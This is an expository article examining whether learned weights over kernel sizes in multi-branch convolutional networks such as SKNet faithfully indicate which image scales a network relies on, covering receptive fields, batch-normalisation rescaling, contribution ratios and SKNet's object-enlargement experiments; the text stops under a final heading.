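# Whether learned weights over convolution kernel sizes show which image scales a network relies on

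## Kernel sizes, learned gates and what it means to rely on a scale

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, most of which apply small learned filters at every position. A filter's kernel size is its width and height. Some networks apply filters of several sizes side by side in one layer, multiply each filter's output by a learned weight and add the results. Researchers often use the trained weights to infer which image scales a network relies on. They take large weights on small filters to mean that it relies on fine texture, and large weights on large filters to mean that it relies on bigger shapes. Few studies have tested this interpretation directly on kernel-size weights. A fair test requires understanding how the weights enter the computation and defining what it means for a network to rely on a scale.

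### From kernel size to pixels

The input to a convolution is a feature map, a grid of numbers; for the first layer, the grid is the image itself. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the kernel as a small grid of weights that slides across the map. At each stop, the layer multiplies every kernel weight by the number beneath it and sums the products to give one entry of an output map. A colour image has three grids, called channels, for red, green and blue, and a layer deep in a network may have hundreds. Stride is the distance the kernel moves between stops, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the output. Dilation spreads the kernel's weights apart, so a kernel of size k at dilation rate d spans k + (k − 1)(d − 1) positions. A 3×3 kernel with dilation 2 therefore spans a 5×5 window but uses only nine of its 25 positions.

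Batch normalisation and then a rectified linear unit (ReLU) usually follow. The first, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training they stay fixed, so the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition per channel. The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

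Kernel size counts positions on a feature map. Image scale is a matter of pixels, the size of a leaf spot or an eye or a whole dog. What connects them is the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect a given unit (one entry of a feature map). Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a chain of layers:

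r = 1 + sum over layers of (kernel size − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

Because strides multiply, the same kernel reaches much further late in a network than early. *Selective Kernel Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a design whose 50-layer version, SKNet-50, has four stages. For an image 224 pixels wide, their maps are 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide, so neighbouring positions lie 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. A 5×5 kernel in the first stage therefore widens the receptive field by 16 pixels, while a 3×3 kernel in the last stage widens it by 64. This means that, whatever the gates do, a smaller kernel does not necessarily capture finer detail. Each kernel also adds to what earlier layers have gathered. ResNet-50, a standard network of the same depth, ends with a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

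The 483 is an upper limit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures an input pixel's influence on a unit by the derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel. It defines the effective receptive field as the region where this influence is more than negligible. Central pixels have more paths through the layers to the unit than outer pixels do, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. For n stacked layers with uniform kernels of size k, the standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12), which grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows linearly with depth. In a network trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 after, with every kernel size unchanged.

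Researchers who apply convolutions to infrared spectra face the same problem in one dimension. *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* (2026) argues that the field's long dispute over small and large kernels is really about the size of the effective receptive field relative to the width of the informative feature.

### Why designers use several sizes at once

Some networks use several kernel sizes because things in images come in different sizes. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a network for diagnosing crop disease, runs 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions in parallel because lesions range from the pinhole punctures made by flea beetles to the merged dead patches of late blight.

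The best-known ancestor is the Inception module, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It sends the same input through 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and through a pooling path, which keeps the largest value in each small window. It then concatenates the results by stacking their channels. The first module takes 64 channels from the 1×1 branch, 128 from the 3×3, 32 from the 5×5 and 32 from pooling, and passes all 256 to the next layer. This design has no number for how much the 5×5 branch counts. The next layer has separate weights for every channel, and people tune the channel counts, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Szegedy and colleagues chose the three kernel sizes for convenience and called it questionable whether the network's quality came from the principles behind its design.

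A kernel's size fixes the window it covers, but training determines what it responds to within that window, so branches do not necessarily specialise by size. *Research on Brain Tumor Classification Method Based on Improved ResNet34 Network* (2025) states the common view that large kernels pick up shape and small ones texture. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026), however, notes that its own branches are learned nonlinear transformations and should not be confused with the fixed Gaussian blurs of classical scale analysis. Branches can also specialise in ways that have little to do with size. In one layer of the original Inception network, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found colour features largely in the 1×1 branch and around half of the representation of animal parts in the 5×5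 branch. A large weight on that 1×1 branch would be evidence about colour at least as much as about fine detail.

### The SKNet block

Li and colleagues replaced concatenation with a weighted sum. They were inspired by the visual cortex, where neurons' receptive fields change size with the stimulus, and wanted units that could do the same. Their block has three steps, which they call split, fuse and select.

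In the split, the input goes through two branches, each consisting of a convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. One branch has a 3×3 kernel and produces the maps U₃. The other is nominally 5×5 and produces U₅, but it uses the dilated 3×3 kernel described above to save computation. Both outputs have the same height, width and number of channels C, so the block can add them position by position.

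The fuse step starts with that addition and then averages each channel over the whole map:

U = U₃ + U₅

s = average of U over all positions, one number per channel

A small fully connected layer compresses these C averages into a shorter vector:

z = ReLU(BN(W·s))

Here W is a learned matrix and BN is batch normalisation. The length of z is usually C/16, with a minimum of 32, so a block with 128 channels is compressed to 32 numbers and one with 1,024 channels to 64.

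In the select step every channel has two learned vectors of its own, here called p and q. A softmax turns their products with z into two positive weights that sum to one, and the weights mix the two maps:

a = e^(p·z) / (e^(p·z) + e^(q·z)), b = 1 − a

V = a·U₃ + b·U₅

Only the difference between p·z and q·z matters, so one of the two sets of vectors is redundant when there are two branches, as Li and colleagues note.

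In a made-up example, one channel has four positions, with U₃ = (0.5, 0, 1.0, 0.5) and U₅ = (2.0, 1.0, 0, 1.0). Their sum is (2.5, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5), which averages to 1.5. That average joins those of the other channels in s. Suppose the resulting compressed vector z gives p·z = 0.9 and q·z = 0.1. Then a = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69 and b ≈ 0.31, and the output is V ≈ (0.97, 0.31, 0.69, 0.66). The 3×3 branch has more than twice the weight of the 5×5 branch, but the 5×5 branch still supplies 1.24 of the outputs' total of 2.62 because its values were larger before weighting. For another image, the two products might be swapped, and the same channel would then put 0.69 on the 5×5 branch.

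SKNet-50 contains 16 of these blocks with a total of 7,552 channels, so it computes 7,552 values of a for every image. Any statement that the network "prefers" 5×5 kernels relies on some average of these values. Each value also applies to the entire map, because the fuse step averages over all positions. If a small bird sits in front of a large building, each channel uses the same value of a for both.

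### Fixed and input-dependent gates

A gate like SKNet's is input-dependent because it computes its weights from each image. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, formulate the block for any number of branches and classify it as "branch attention", along with designs that gate whole layers or mix several kernels of the same size. Designs differ in how finely they apply the weights. SKNet has a weight for each channel in each branch, while *SUP-MCRL* (2026), which decodes brain recordings of people looking at pictures, has only one weight per branch for each sample. *PFGNet* (2026), which predicts how image sequences continue, gates more finely, with a separate softmax at every pixel over kernels of size 9, 15 and 31.

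A fixed gate is much simpler. It has one trained number per branch, which a softmax or similar function may turn into shares, and these shares are the same for every channel and every image. With a softmax, trained values of 0.9 and 0.1 make the layer compute 0.69·U₃ + 0.31·U₅. Such weights can at most support a claim about how the network behaves in general. They can't help explain why the network gave a particular answer to a particular image, whereas input-dependent weights might.

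*Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones* (2026) uses a gate closely related to the fixed gate, but applies it to self-attention, which combines information from the whole map. One learned number per stage scales the self-attention branch relative to 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions. Its magnitude rises from 0.258 in the earliest gated stage to 0.451 in the next and 0.720 in the last, which the paper presents as direct support for placing attention late in a network.

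Some gates fall in between. *A Unified Resolution-Conditioned Framework for Orthogonal Line-Scanning Image Fusion* (2026) presents a network that merges pairs of microscope scans. The network computes softmax weights over three convolutions from the slit width, a known microscope setting, so two specimens scanned at the same setting get the same weights.

### The claim, and three kinds of reliance

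That microscope paper also treats learned weights as evidence of which scales a network relies on. Its three convolutions span 3, 13 and 25 positions. The paper gives these spans in pixels, but they are pixels of a feature map, and the network halves the image's resolution before the first layer that uses these convolutions. The paper concludes that the learned weights "reveal" that scale selection depends mainly on layer depth, with early layers favouring small fields for detail and deep layers favouring larger ones for structure. Li and colleagues interpret SKNet's weights similarly.

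The general claim is that a large gating weight on a kernel size means the network uses image structure of that size. This involves two inferences, one from the weight to the importance of the branch and one from the branch to the size of the image structure. Either could fail while the other holds. "Uses" is also vague, and at least three different experiments could define it.

Suppose a trained network puts a weight of 0.8 on its 5×5 branch. An experimenter can set that branch's output to zero or to its average value and see whether the network's answers change. If they do, the trained network relies on that branch. It matters where the output is zeroed, because SKNet's gate takes its input from the sum of both branches. Zeroing U₅ before the sum also changes the weights a and b, while zeroing b·U₅ after the gate leaves a unchanged.

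The experimenter can also train a new network from scratch without the 5×5 branch and compare accuracy, as Li and colleagues did for several combinations of kernels. A drop in accuracy shows reliance under retraining, which depends more on the task and architecture than on any one set of weights. The result can easily differ from that of removing the branch from a trained network. The trained network may fail badly because its later layers have adapted to the branch, while a retrained one does fine because two stacked 3×3 kernels have the same receptive field as a single 5×5 kernel. *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* warns that comparisons of small and large kernels are hard to interpret unless the studies match, or at least report, receptive field, parameter count and training procedure.

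The remaining option is to change the image and leave the network as it is. Blurring removes fine structure, and other filters remove coarse structure. If the network's answers change, it relies on image structure of the size removed. Only this experiment tests reliance on image scale itself, but it doesn't show which branch detected the structure, because a 5×5 kernel can also respond to fine texture.

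A gating weight belongs to one trained network, so at most it could measure what that network relies on. But people use it to draw conclusions about the image, such as "detail" in one place and "structure" in another.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations of language models, a distinction that fits this case closely. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. To show the harm that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can do, they give the example of a judge who sees one for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

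It is easy to mistake a plausible reading of kernel-size weights for a faithful one, because people already have an idea of what the weights should look like. Five years before SKNet, Szegedy and colleagues expected, on general grounds, that the share of larger kernels should increase in higher layers. If a gate's weights shift towards larger kernels with depth, they match that expectation, which makes the reading plausible but is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

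A gating weight multiplies its branch's output, but any claim about image structure based on that weight is an interpretation, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. A reasonable defense of the weights is that they are part of the computation, not an explanation produced afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this kind of argument and reject it as it stands. They hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, and they point to attention weights in language models, another kind of learned gate, whose faithfulness later work called into doubt.

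Erasure is a common check on an explanation. Removing what the explanation ranks highest should change the decision, and removing what it ranks lowest should not. For a gate, that means removing the heavily weighted branch and then the lightly weighted one. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such checks to an assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts contribute independently. SKNet violates this assumption by design, since each branch helps set the other's weight.

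They also advise asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all, because any explanation simplifies and will always fail on some input. For example, a gate's weights could accurately show which scales a network relies on in its early layers but not in its late layers, where even a 3×3 kernel already covers most of an object such as a dog.

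## What the mathematics lets a gating weight say

How much a branch adds to a gated layer's output depends on its weight and the size of the numbers the weight multiplies. Training adjusts both, so the weight alone does not show how much the branch contributes.

### One function, opposite rankings

Take a layer with a fixed gate that puts 0.8 on a 3×3 branch and 0.2 on a 5×5 branch:

V = 0.8·U₃ + 0.2·U₅

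Now multiply the output of the 3×3 branch by 4 and the output of the 5×5 branch by 0.25, and swap the two weights:

V = 0.2·(4·U₃) + 0.8·(0.25·U₅) = 0.8·U₃ + 0.2·U₅

The weights are still positive and still sum to one, as a softmax requires. The layer's output is the same for every image, so the rest of the network behaves the same way. Yet anyone ranking the branches by weight would call the first version a 3×3 network and the second a 5×5 network. The same is possible with any new pair of positive weights that sum to one, because multiplying each branch's output by its old weight divided by its new one leaves the function unchanged. For instance, changing the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each requires multipliers of 1.6 and 0.4.

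This would be a curiosity if a trained network had no way to change the size of a branch's output, but the usual branch has an easy one. Call the standardised value in batch normalisation x̂, the learned scale γ and the learned shift β. Any positive factor c on γ and β passes straight through the ReLU that follows:

ReLU(cγ·x̂ + cβ) = c·ReLU(γ·x̂ + β)

With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a standardised value of 1 becomes 0.6 and a value of −1 becomes zero. With γ and β four times as large, the results are 2.4 and zero. The network can therefore quadruple a branch's output by quadrupling γ and β in each channel. Multiplying all the convolution kernel's weights by the same factor doesn't have this effect because the normalisation divides that factor out, as *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) points out.

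Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem while trying to shrink networks. In *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, they wanted one scaling factor per channel to identify which channels they could delete, and they considered where to put it. In a network without batch normalisation, they call such factors "not meaningful" as measures of importance, since the convolution's weights can grow as the factor shrinks. A factor placed before batch normalisation has no effect. One placed after it duplicates γ, batch normalisation's own scaling factor, so each channel has two scaling factors in a row. A kernel-size gate also comes after batch normalisation, with only a ReLU in between.

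Liu and colleagues solved their problem by dropping the extra factor and using γ itself. During training, they added a penalty on the absolute values of all the γs, which pushed many of them close to zero. They then deleted the channels with the smallest γs and trained the remaining network a little longer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a VGG network with 70% of its channels removed had an error of 6.20%, against 6.34% for the full network. This is evidence that a learned multiplier can rank the parts of a network usefully. But the network was trained with a penalty designed for that purpose, and because of the extra training, the result shows what the network can learn to do without, not what it was using.

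Ye and colleagues justify using γ as a measure of importance on the ground that it multiplies a quantity that has already been standardised. They compare this to linear regression, where coefficients are comparable only after the predictors have been normalised. Measuring height in metres instead of centimetres makes its coefficient a hundred times larger but leaves the predictions unchanged. A gating weight applied after γ and β is a coefficient on a predictor in unknown units. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) gives a weaker reason for using γ, which is that it multiplies every pixel of its channel. That can't be the whole reason, because a gating weight does the same and the example above reverses its ranking. Even for γ, Ye and colleagues concede that they have no strong theoretical guarantee.

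### Gates computed from the image

SKNet breaks the exact symmetry in two ways. Suppose someone multiplies its branches by constants c₃ and c₅ and wants the same output for every image. The new weights would have to be a/c₃ and b/c₅, and they would have to sum to one:

a/c₃ + (1 − a)/c₅ = 1

A fixed gate has only one value of a, and many pairs of constants satisfy the equation. In SKNet, a changes from image to image, and the only pair that satisfies the equation for two different values of a is c₃ = c₅ = 1.

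The other obstacle is that SKNet computes its weights from the sum of the branches, so rescaling a branch also changes the gate's input. In the made-up channel from the previous section, multiplying the branches by 4 and 0.25 raises the gate's input from 1.5 to 2.25, so the weights change even though the image has not. Dai, Gieseke and colleagues make a related criticism in *Attentional Feature Fusion*. They argue that simply adding the branches ignores how much they may differ in scale and content, and that the quality of the resulting weights depends heavily on this first step.

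SKNet's weights still don't measure how much each branch contributes. The output depends on the product of a branch's weight and its size, so two training runs could reach nearly the same function with different weights. But because the gate depends on the input, its weights can be compared between images. A trained network's γs and βs are the same for every image, so branch scaling can't explain why a channel's weight on the 5×5 branch is 0.3 for one photograph and 0.6 for another. Scaling could explain why the 5×5 branch has a larger weight than the 3×3 branch for a single photograph, so the larger weight doesn't show that the 5×5 branch matters more.

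### How training settles on one set of weights

All these equivalent networks compute the same function, but training with weight decay favours those with smaller parameters, because it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. Li and colleagues use weight decay at a strength of 0.0001 for their large models and 0.00004 for their small ones.

In the example with the fixed gate, suppose each branch has one γ, equal to 1, and a β of zero. The squared γs then sum to 2. In the reversed version the γs are 4 and 0.25 and their squares sum to about 16, so decay strongly penalizes the reversal. The smallest possible sum is about 1.74, which occurs when the weights are about 0.72 and 0.28, a ratio of (0.8/0.2)^(2/3), or about 2.5. Decay on the γs therefore preserves the ranking of the weights but narrows the gap between them, which gives some support to interpreting the weights.

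The effect depends, however, on which parameters the penalty covers. If it covers the numbers that go into the softmax but not the γs, it pulls both weights towards 0.5, and the γs can make up the entire difference without increasing the penalty. The network then computes the same function with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A softmax temperature, which divides the numbers before the softmax, would shift the weights in another way.

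Decay is also weak, and training stops after a set number of steps. Ye and colleagues note that gradient descent explores equivalent settings very inefficiently and may take a long time to move from one to another, so the result can depend on the starting point. If a gate starts with equal weights but one branch has larger outputs, that branch's weight gets a larger gradient, because the gradient is proportional to the output. Ye and colleagues use this effect when they train a network for pruning. Before training, they multiply its γs by a constant and divide the next layer's weights by the same constant. The network still computes the same function, but the gradients change, and so does the path of the γs under the sparsity penalty.

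Penalising the sum of the gating weights' absolute values, as Liu and colleagues did with γ, has no effect when the weights come from a softmax. Softmax weights are positive and always sum to one, so the penalty is constant, its gradient is zero, and it can't push any scale towards zero. Erden's *Multiscale Aggregated Hierarchical Attention (MAHA)* (2025), which combines several resolutions of a text with softmax weights, had such a penalty in its training code.

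*DARTS* (2018), a method for designing networks automatically, tries to prevent the scaling problem. It trains softmax weights over candidate operations, then keeps the operations with the largest weights. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) lists the seven candidates, which include ordinary and dilated convolutions at 3×3 and 5×5, so the weights are partly kernel-size weights. During the search, *DARTS* switches off γ and β in every batch normalisation "to avoid rescaling the outputs of the candidate operations", and starts all the softmax weights equal.

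*Sandwich Batch Normalization* (2021) tried a search with those scales and shifts turned on. It argues that giving each path its own scale and shift may make some operations learn faster than others, leading to "unfair competition". Adding a scale and shift shared by all paths gave better search results than using separate ones alone or switching γ and β back on in the original method. These results measure the quality of the networks found, so they support the argument about fairness only indirectly.

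### Large kernels can do the work of small ones

Even if the scaling problem were solved and a large weight on the 5×5 branch did mean that the branch matters, it wouldn't show that the network uses coarse structure, because kernel size sets only the maximum size of the window. A 3×3 kernel with a border of zeros is a 5×5 kernel, so a 5×5 branch can compute anything that a 3×3 branch can, including the finest texture filter.

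If the branches are purely linear and the gate is fixed, the division into branches disappears altogether. Write K₃ for the small kernel with its border of zeros and K₅ for the large one. Convolution is linear, so applying each kernel, weighting the results and adding them is the same as applying one combined kernel:

M = a·K₃ + b·K₅

Of the 25 entries of M, the 16 on the border come from the 5×5 branch alone. The nine in the middle are sums, and many pairs of kernels give the same sums. If the central entry of M is 1 and both weights are 0.5, the central entries of K₃ and K₅ could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. A layer could even have a weight of 0.9 on its 5×5 branch and still compute only a 3×3 convolution, if the border entries of K₅ are all zero.

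Engineers merge branches in this way to save time. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PKINet-v2*, built a network that finds objects such as ships, bridges and vehicles in aerial and satellite photographs. Each of its blocks has five parallel branches that filter every channel separately:

- a strip branch, made of a 1×19 convolution followed by a 19×1 one
- three convolutions with dilation 3 and kernels of 7×7, 5×5 and 3×3, which span 19, 13 and 7 positions
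- an ordinary 3×3 convolution

Each branch ends in its own batch normalisation, with no ReLU, and the block then adds the five results. The learned scale γ in each branch's normalisation acts as its gate, as there is no separate one. After training, Cai and colleagues multiply each kernel by its γ, divide it by the stored standard deviation, align the centres of all five kernels and add them. This produces a single 19×19 kernel with identical outputs. Merging raises the speed of the small version of the network from 43.4 to 54.6 images per second. The five γs cannot be recovered from the merged network alone, because many sets of branches produce the same kernel.

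SKNet's branches can't be merged exactly. Each branch applies a ReLU before the addition, and the sum of two ReLUs can differ from the ReLU of the sum. For the values 2 and −1, the first is 2 and the second is 1. The gating weights also vary with the image. The nominal 5×5 kernel is dilated, so it samples only every second position in each direction. It shares only the central position with the dense 3×3 kernel, so neither kernel can fully reproduce the other.

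That makes SKNet's branches more distinct than a true 3×3 and 5×5 pair would be, but it doesn't make the dilated branch a detector of coarse structure. The finest possible stripes are one position wide and alternate between 1 and −1. A dilated kernel centred on a stripe of 1s samples a 1 at all nine of its positions, so it gives the same output there as it would on a uniform patch of 1s.

Small kernels are also unreliable indicators of fine structure, because they respond to the edges and slopes of large features. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* gives a one-dimensional example from infrared spectra. Water produces an absorption band 50 to 100 nanometres wide, while a kernel of width 3 in the first layer covers only 3 to 9 nanometres. The kernel can detect slope, so it can respond all along the flank of the band, which is many times its own width. It has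 trouble distinguishing that flank from a slow drift of the baseline.

### From kernel size to image scale

Even the upper limit is measured in feature-map positions, so its size in pixels depends on the layer. A kernel's span, the distance in pixels between its outermost positions, is its size minus one, multiplied by the number of pixels between neighbouring positions. The spans for the four stages of SKNet-50 are as follows.

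| Stage | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Span of the 3×3 branch, in pixels | Span of the nominal 5×5 branch, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

The 5×5 branch of each stage has the same span as the 3×3 branch of the next. If a network moved all its weight from 5×5 in the first stage to 3×3 in the second, it would appear to have switched from coarse to fine, though its kernels would still span 16 pixels. An average weight for "3×3" over the whole network mixes spans from 8 to 64 pixels. Dilation also changes the span without changing the kernel size or the number of kernel weights. The infrared review compares three layers of width-3 kernels without dilation, which together reach 7 positions, with three that have dilations of 1, 2 and 4, which reach 15.

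These spans are all theoretical. The effective receptive field also depends on the values inside the kernels. Luo and colleagues analysed an idealised stack of n identical linear layers whose kernel weights are positive and sum to one. The squared width of its effective field is n times the variance of the kernel weights, treated as a distribution over positions. In one dimension, a width-3 kernel with equal weights has a variance of 0.67, and a width-5 kernel with equal weights has a variance of 2. But a width-5 kernel with weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 has a variance of only 0.5, so a stack of these has a narrower effective field than an equally deep stack of the equal-weight width-3 kernels.

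The same calculation gives the best argument for reading the weights as evidence of scale. If a gate mixes two such kernels with the same centre, the variance of the mixture is the weighted average of their variances. Weights of 0.69 and 0.31 on the plain kernels of width 3 and 5 give a variance of about 1.08, and moving weight to the larger kernel raises it. Li and colleagues say much the same of SKNet, that different weights on the branches produce effective receptive fields of different sizes. In the idealised case, this is true as long as the values inside the kernels are fixed. They are fixed within one trained network, so it is reasonable to expect that raising the 5×5 weight widens the field if the large kernel uses its border. The argument does not hold between two networks or two layers, because their kernels differ.

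Luo and colleagues also measured trained networks. One that classified CIFAR-10 images had a theoretical field of 74 by 74 pixels, far larger than the 32-by-32 images, but its effective field didn't fill the image. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, shrink the effective field, while dilation and larger strides widen it.

Newer work has also found a gap between the input a model's design lets it use and the input it uses after training. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) measured how much of a model's sensitivity lies close to the point it is predicting. One model could in principle draw on the whole input, but its effective field remained local after training. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which simulates how the internal structure of materials changes,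 reports that networks' effective fields adapt during training to the correlations in the data.

Very large kernels widen the effective field, but they can also change its shape. *MKSNet* (2025) summarises comparisons in which RepLKNet, a network built around such kernels, had a much larger effective field than the standard ResNet, whose field barely grew with added depth. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) found that influence in two other large-kernel networks no longer declined smoothly from the centre in the way Luo and colleagues described. In one it peaked in odd places, and in the other it was similar near the centre and far away. Wang and Xi obtained a comparably wide field by combining kernels of 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11, so similar reach can evidently come from very different kernel sizes. In one version of their network, this combination reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard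 set of photographs in a thousand classes, against 81.8% with kernels of 27×27, 29×29 and 31×31.

### One weight for a whole image

SKNet computes its weights from an average over all positions in the feature map, so a small object can contribute little to them even when the response to it is strong. In the first stage the map has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, and an object that covers 1% of the image occupies about 31 of them. Suppose the 3×3 branch has a value of 10 on the object and zero elsewhere, while the 5×5 branch has a value of 1 on the background and zero on the object. The object adds 0.1 to the average and the background adds 0.99. The object therefore accounts for only 9% of the average, although the response to it is ten times as strong.

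Dai and colleagues argue that SKNet and similar designs favour large objects because they average each map down to one number, which can erase most of the signal from a small object. They add that most of the labelled objects in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, cover less than 1% of the image. Their alternative adds a term computed separately at each position to the global average, so every position gets its own weight. In every setting they tried, this mixture was more accurate than versions with the same number of parameters that used two global terms or two local ones. A single weight per channel therefore seems to discard information about position that a network can use.

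A moderate weight can have several meanings. A weight of 0.5 could suit everything in the image, or it could be a compromise between the 0.9 that would suit a small bird and the 0.4 that would suit a large building. Averaging over channels adds another ambiguity. If the mean weight on the 5×5 branch is 0.5, all the channels could be at 0.5, or half could be at 0.9 and half at 0.1. In the second case each channel strongly favors one kernel size, but the mean doesn't show this.

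### Measuring the output instead of the weight

Since the trouble begins with the unknown size of the branch outputs, an obvious repair is to measure them. The contribution ratio of a branch is the size of its output after gating, divided by the summed sizes of all the gated outputs. For two branches,

R₃ = |a·U₃| / (|a·U₃| + |b·U₅|)

where the bars stand for the average absolute value over all positions, and over many images if the aim is to describe the network in general. Rescaling a branch and adjusting its weight to match leaves a·U₃ unchanged, so the ratio is immune to the reversal at the start of this section. In the made-up SKNet channel, where the weights were 0.69 and 0.31, the ratios are 0.53 and 0.47, which is close to an even split.

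A branch can have a high contribution ratio, though, without carrying any information about the image. Suppose one branch outputs 10 at every position of every image, while the other varies between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5. With weights of 0.5 each, the constant branch has a contribution ratio of 95%, even though its output is the same for every image. Ye and colleagues use the fact that constant outputs carry no information in their pruning method. When a channel's γ reaches zero, its output is constant, so they delete the channel and add its effect to the bias of the next layer. This is exact except near the borders of the map, where convolutions pad the input with zeros. The example also shows why the method of removing a branch in an experiment matters. Setting the constant branch to zero would shift every sum by 5 and might ruin the network's answers, while replacing it with its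 average would change nothing.

Using the standard deviation of each gated output instead of its average size prevents constant branches from getting high ratios, but it doesn't separate useful variation from useless variation. A branch that follows the photograph's overall brightness may vary a lot even if the later layers don't use it. In designs without a ReLU before the sum, two branches can also have large outputs of opposite sign that cancel, so both have high ratios though little of either remains in the sum.

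Correlated branches are a harder case. If both branches compute the same map f, then V = a·f + b·f = f for any weights that sum to one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same function as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the contribution ratio only repeats whichever weights training produced. Exact copies are unlikely, but partial overlap is to be expected, because the branches receive the same input and a large kernel can reproduce a small one.

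Retraining a network with only one kind of layer shows how well that layer can replace another. Wang and Xi trained one version of their network with only their large-kernel module, which reached 78.4% accuracy, and another with only a 3×3 convolution whose sampling points can move, which reached 78.5%. This doesn't cleanly compare large kernels with small ones, because the large-kernel module also contains some 3×3 convolutions and movable sampling points can reach beyond a fixed 3×3 window. Still, if either module alone can nearly match the full network, the weights in a network that has both could take almost any values.

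### When a weight would be informative

For the weights to rank the branches correctly, the branch outputs would need to have the same size. This means normalising each one immediately before the gate, with no learned scale or shift in between. *DARTS* comes close to this during its search. Cai and colleagues also normalise every branch, but they keep the learned scale γ, so the branches' relative sizes can still vary.

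The branches would also need distinct content. If two normalised outputs with weights a and b are uncorrelated, the variance of their weighted sum is a² + b², and each branch has a definite share of it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the shares are 94% and 6%, so even in this case the weights rank the branches correctly but understate the difference between them. If the outputs have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.29. The last term, about 30% of the total, depends on both branches, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

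The layer after the gate receives the sum of the branches, so it can't enlarge one branch and shrink another within a channel, but it can multiply one channel by a large number and another by almost zero. This scaling doesn't affect a comparison of two branches in the same channel, but an average of gating weights over channels counts a channel scaled to almost zero as much as one scaled up. Averages over a whole network must therefore correct for this scaling unless there is none.

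These conditions would only justify inferring from a weight how much the network relies on a branch. Inferring reliance on an image scale would also require knowing that each branch responds to structure of a particular size in pixels. Fixed blurs or band-pass filters in front of the branches could guarantee this, but freely trained kernels of different sizes do not, so the sizes they respond to have to be measured.

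## Weights read off trained networks

In most studies of kernel-size gates, researchers run images through the intact network, average the gating weights and look for a pattern. SKNet's weights don't reliably rank its branches, but changes in them between images can still be informative.

### SKNet and enlarged objects

Li and colleagues tested whether SKNet's gate responds to the size of the object in an image. They enlarged the central object in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in steps from 1.0 to 2.0 times its original size, by cropping the centre of each image and resizing the crop. They then recorded the gate's weights in a trained SKNet-50.

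In most channels of the last block of the second stage, the weight on the 5×5 branch rose as the object grew, both in two randomly chosen images and on average over the whole set. The difference between the mean 5×5 weight and the mean 3×3 weight, taken over all channels, also increased with object size in the last blocks of the first two stages. This pattern disappeared in the last block of the network.

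Li and colleagues found the same result in each of the 1,000 classes. When they enlarged a class's 50 validation images from 1.0 to 1.5 times, the weights in the early and middle blocks shifted towards the 5×5 branch. They conclude that the early parts of the network select kernel sizes through "semantic awareness of objects' sizes". They suggest that kernel size matters less in the last layers because the features there already partly encode scale.

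The shifts are small. The *Supplementary Material for "Selective Kernel Networks"* plots the weights for eight more images. In the second-stage block, the 5×5 weights, averaged over groups of 16 channels, lie between roughly 0.375 and 0.55. The mean weights of the two kernels differ by at most about 0.2 in all four blocks plotted, so the most uneven split is about 0.6 to 0.4. When an object grows, the network on average adjusts a fairly even mixture of small and large kernels rather than switching from one to the other, although single channels may shift further.

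This is good evidence that the gate responds to its input in a regular way. The weights all come from one network with fixed parameters, and a pattern that holds over 50,000 images is not due to chance. It is much less clear which features of the input the gate responds to.

### What else changes when an object grows

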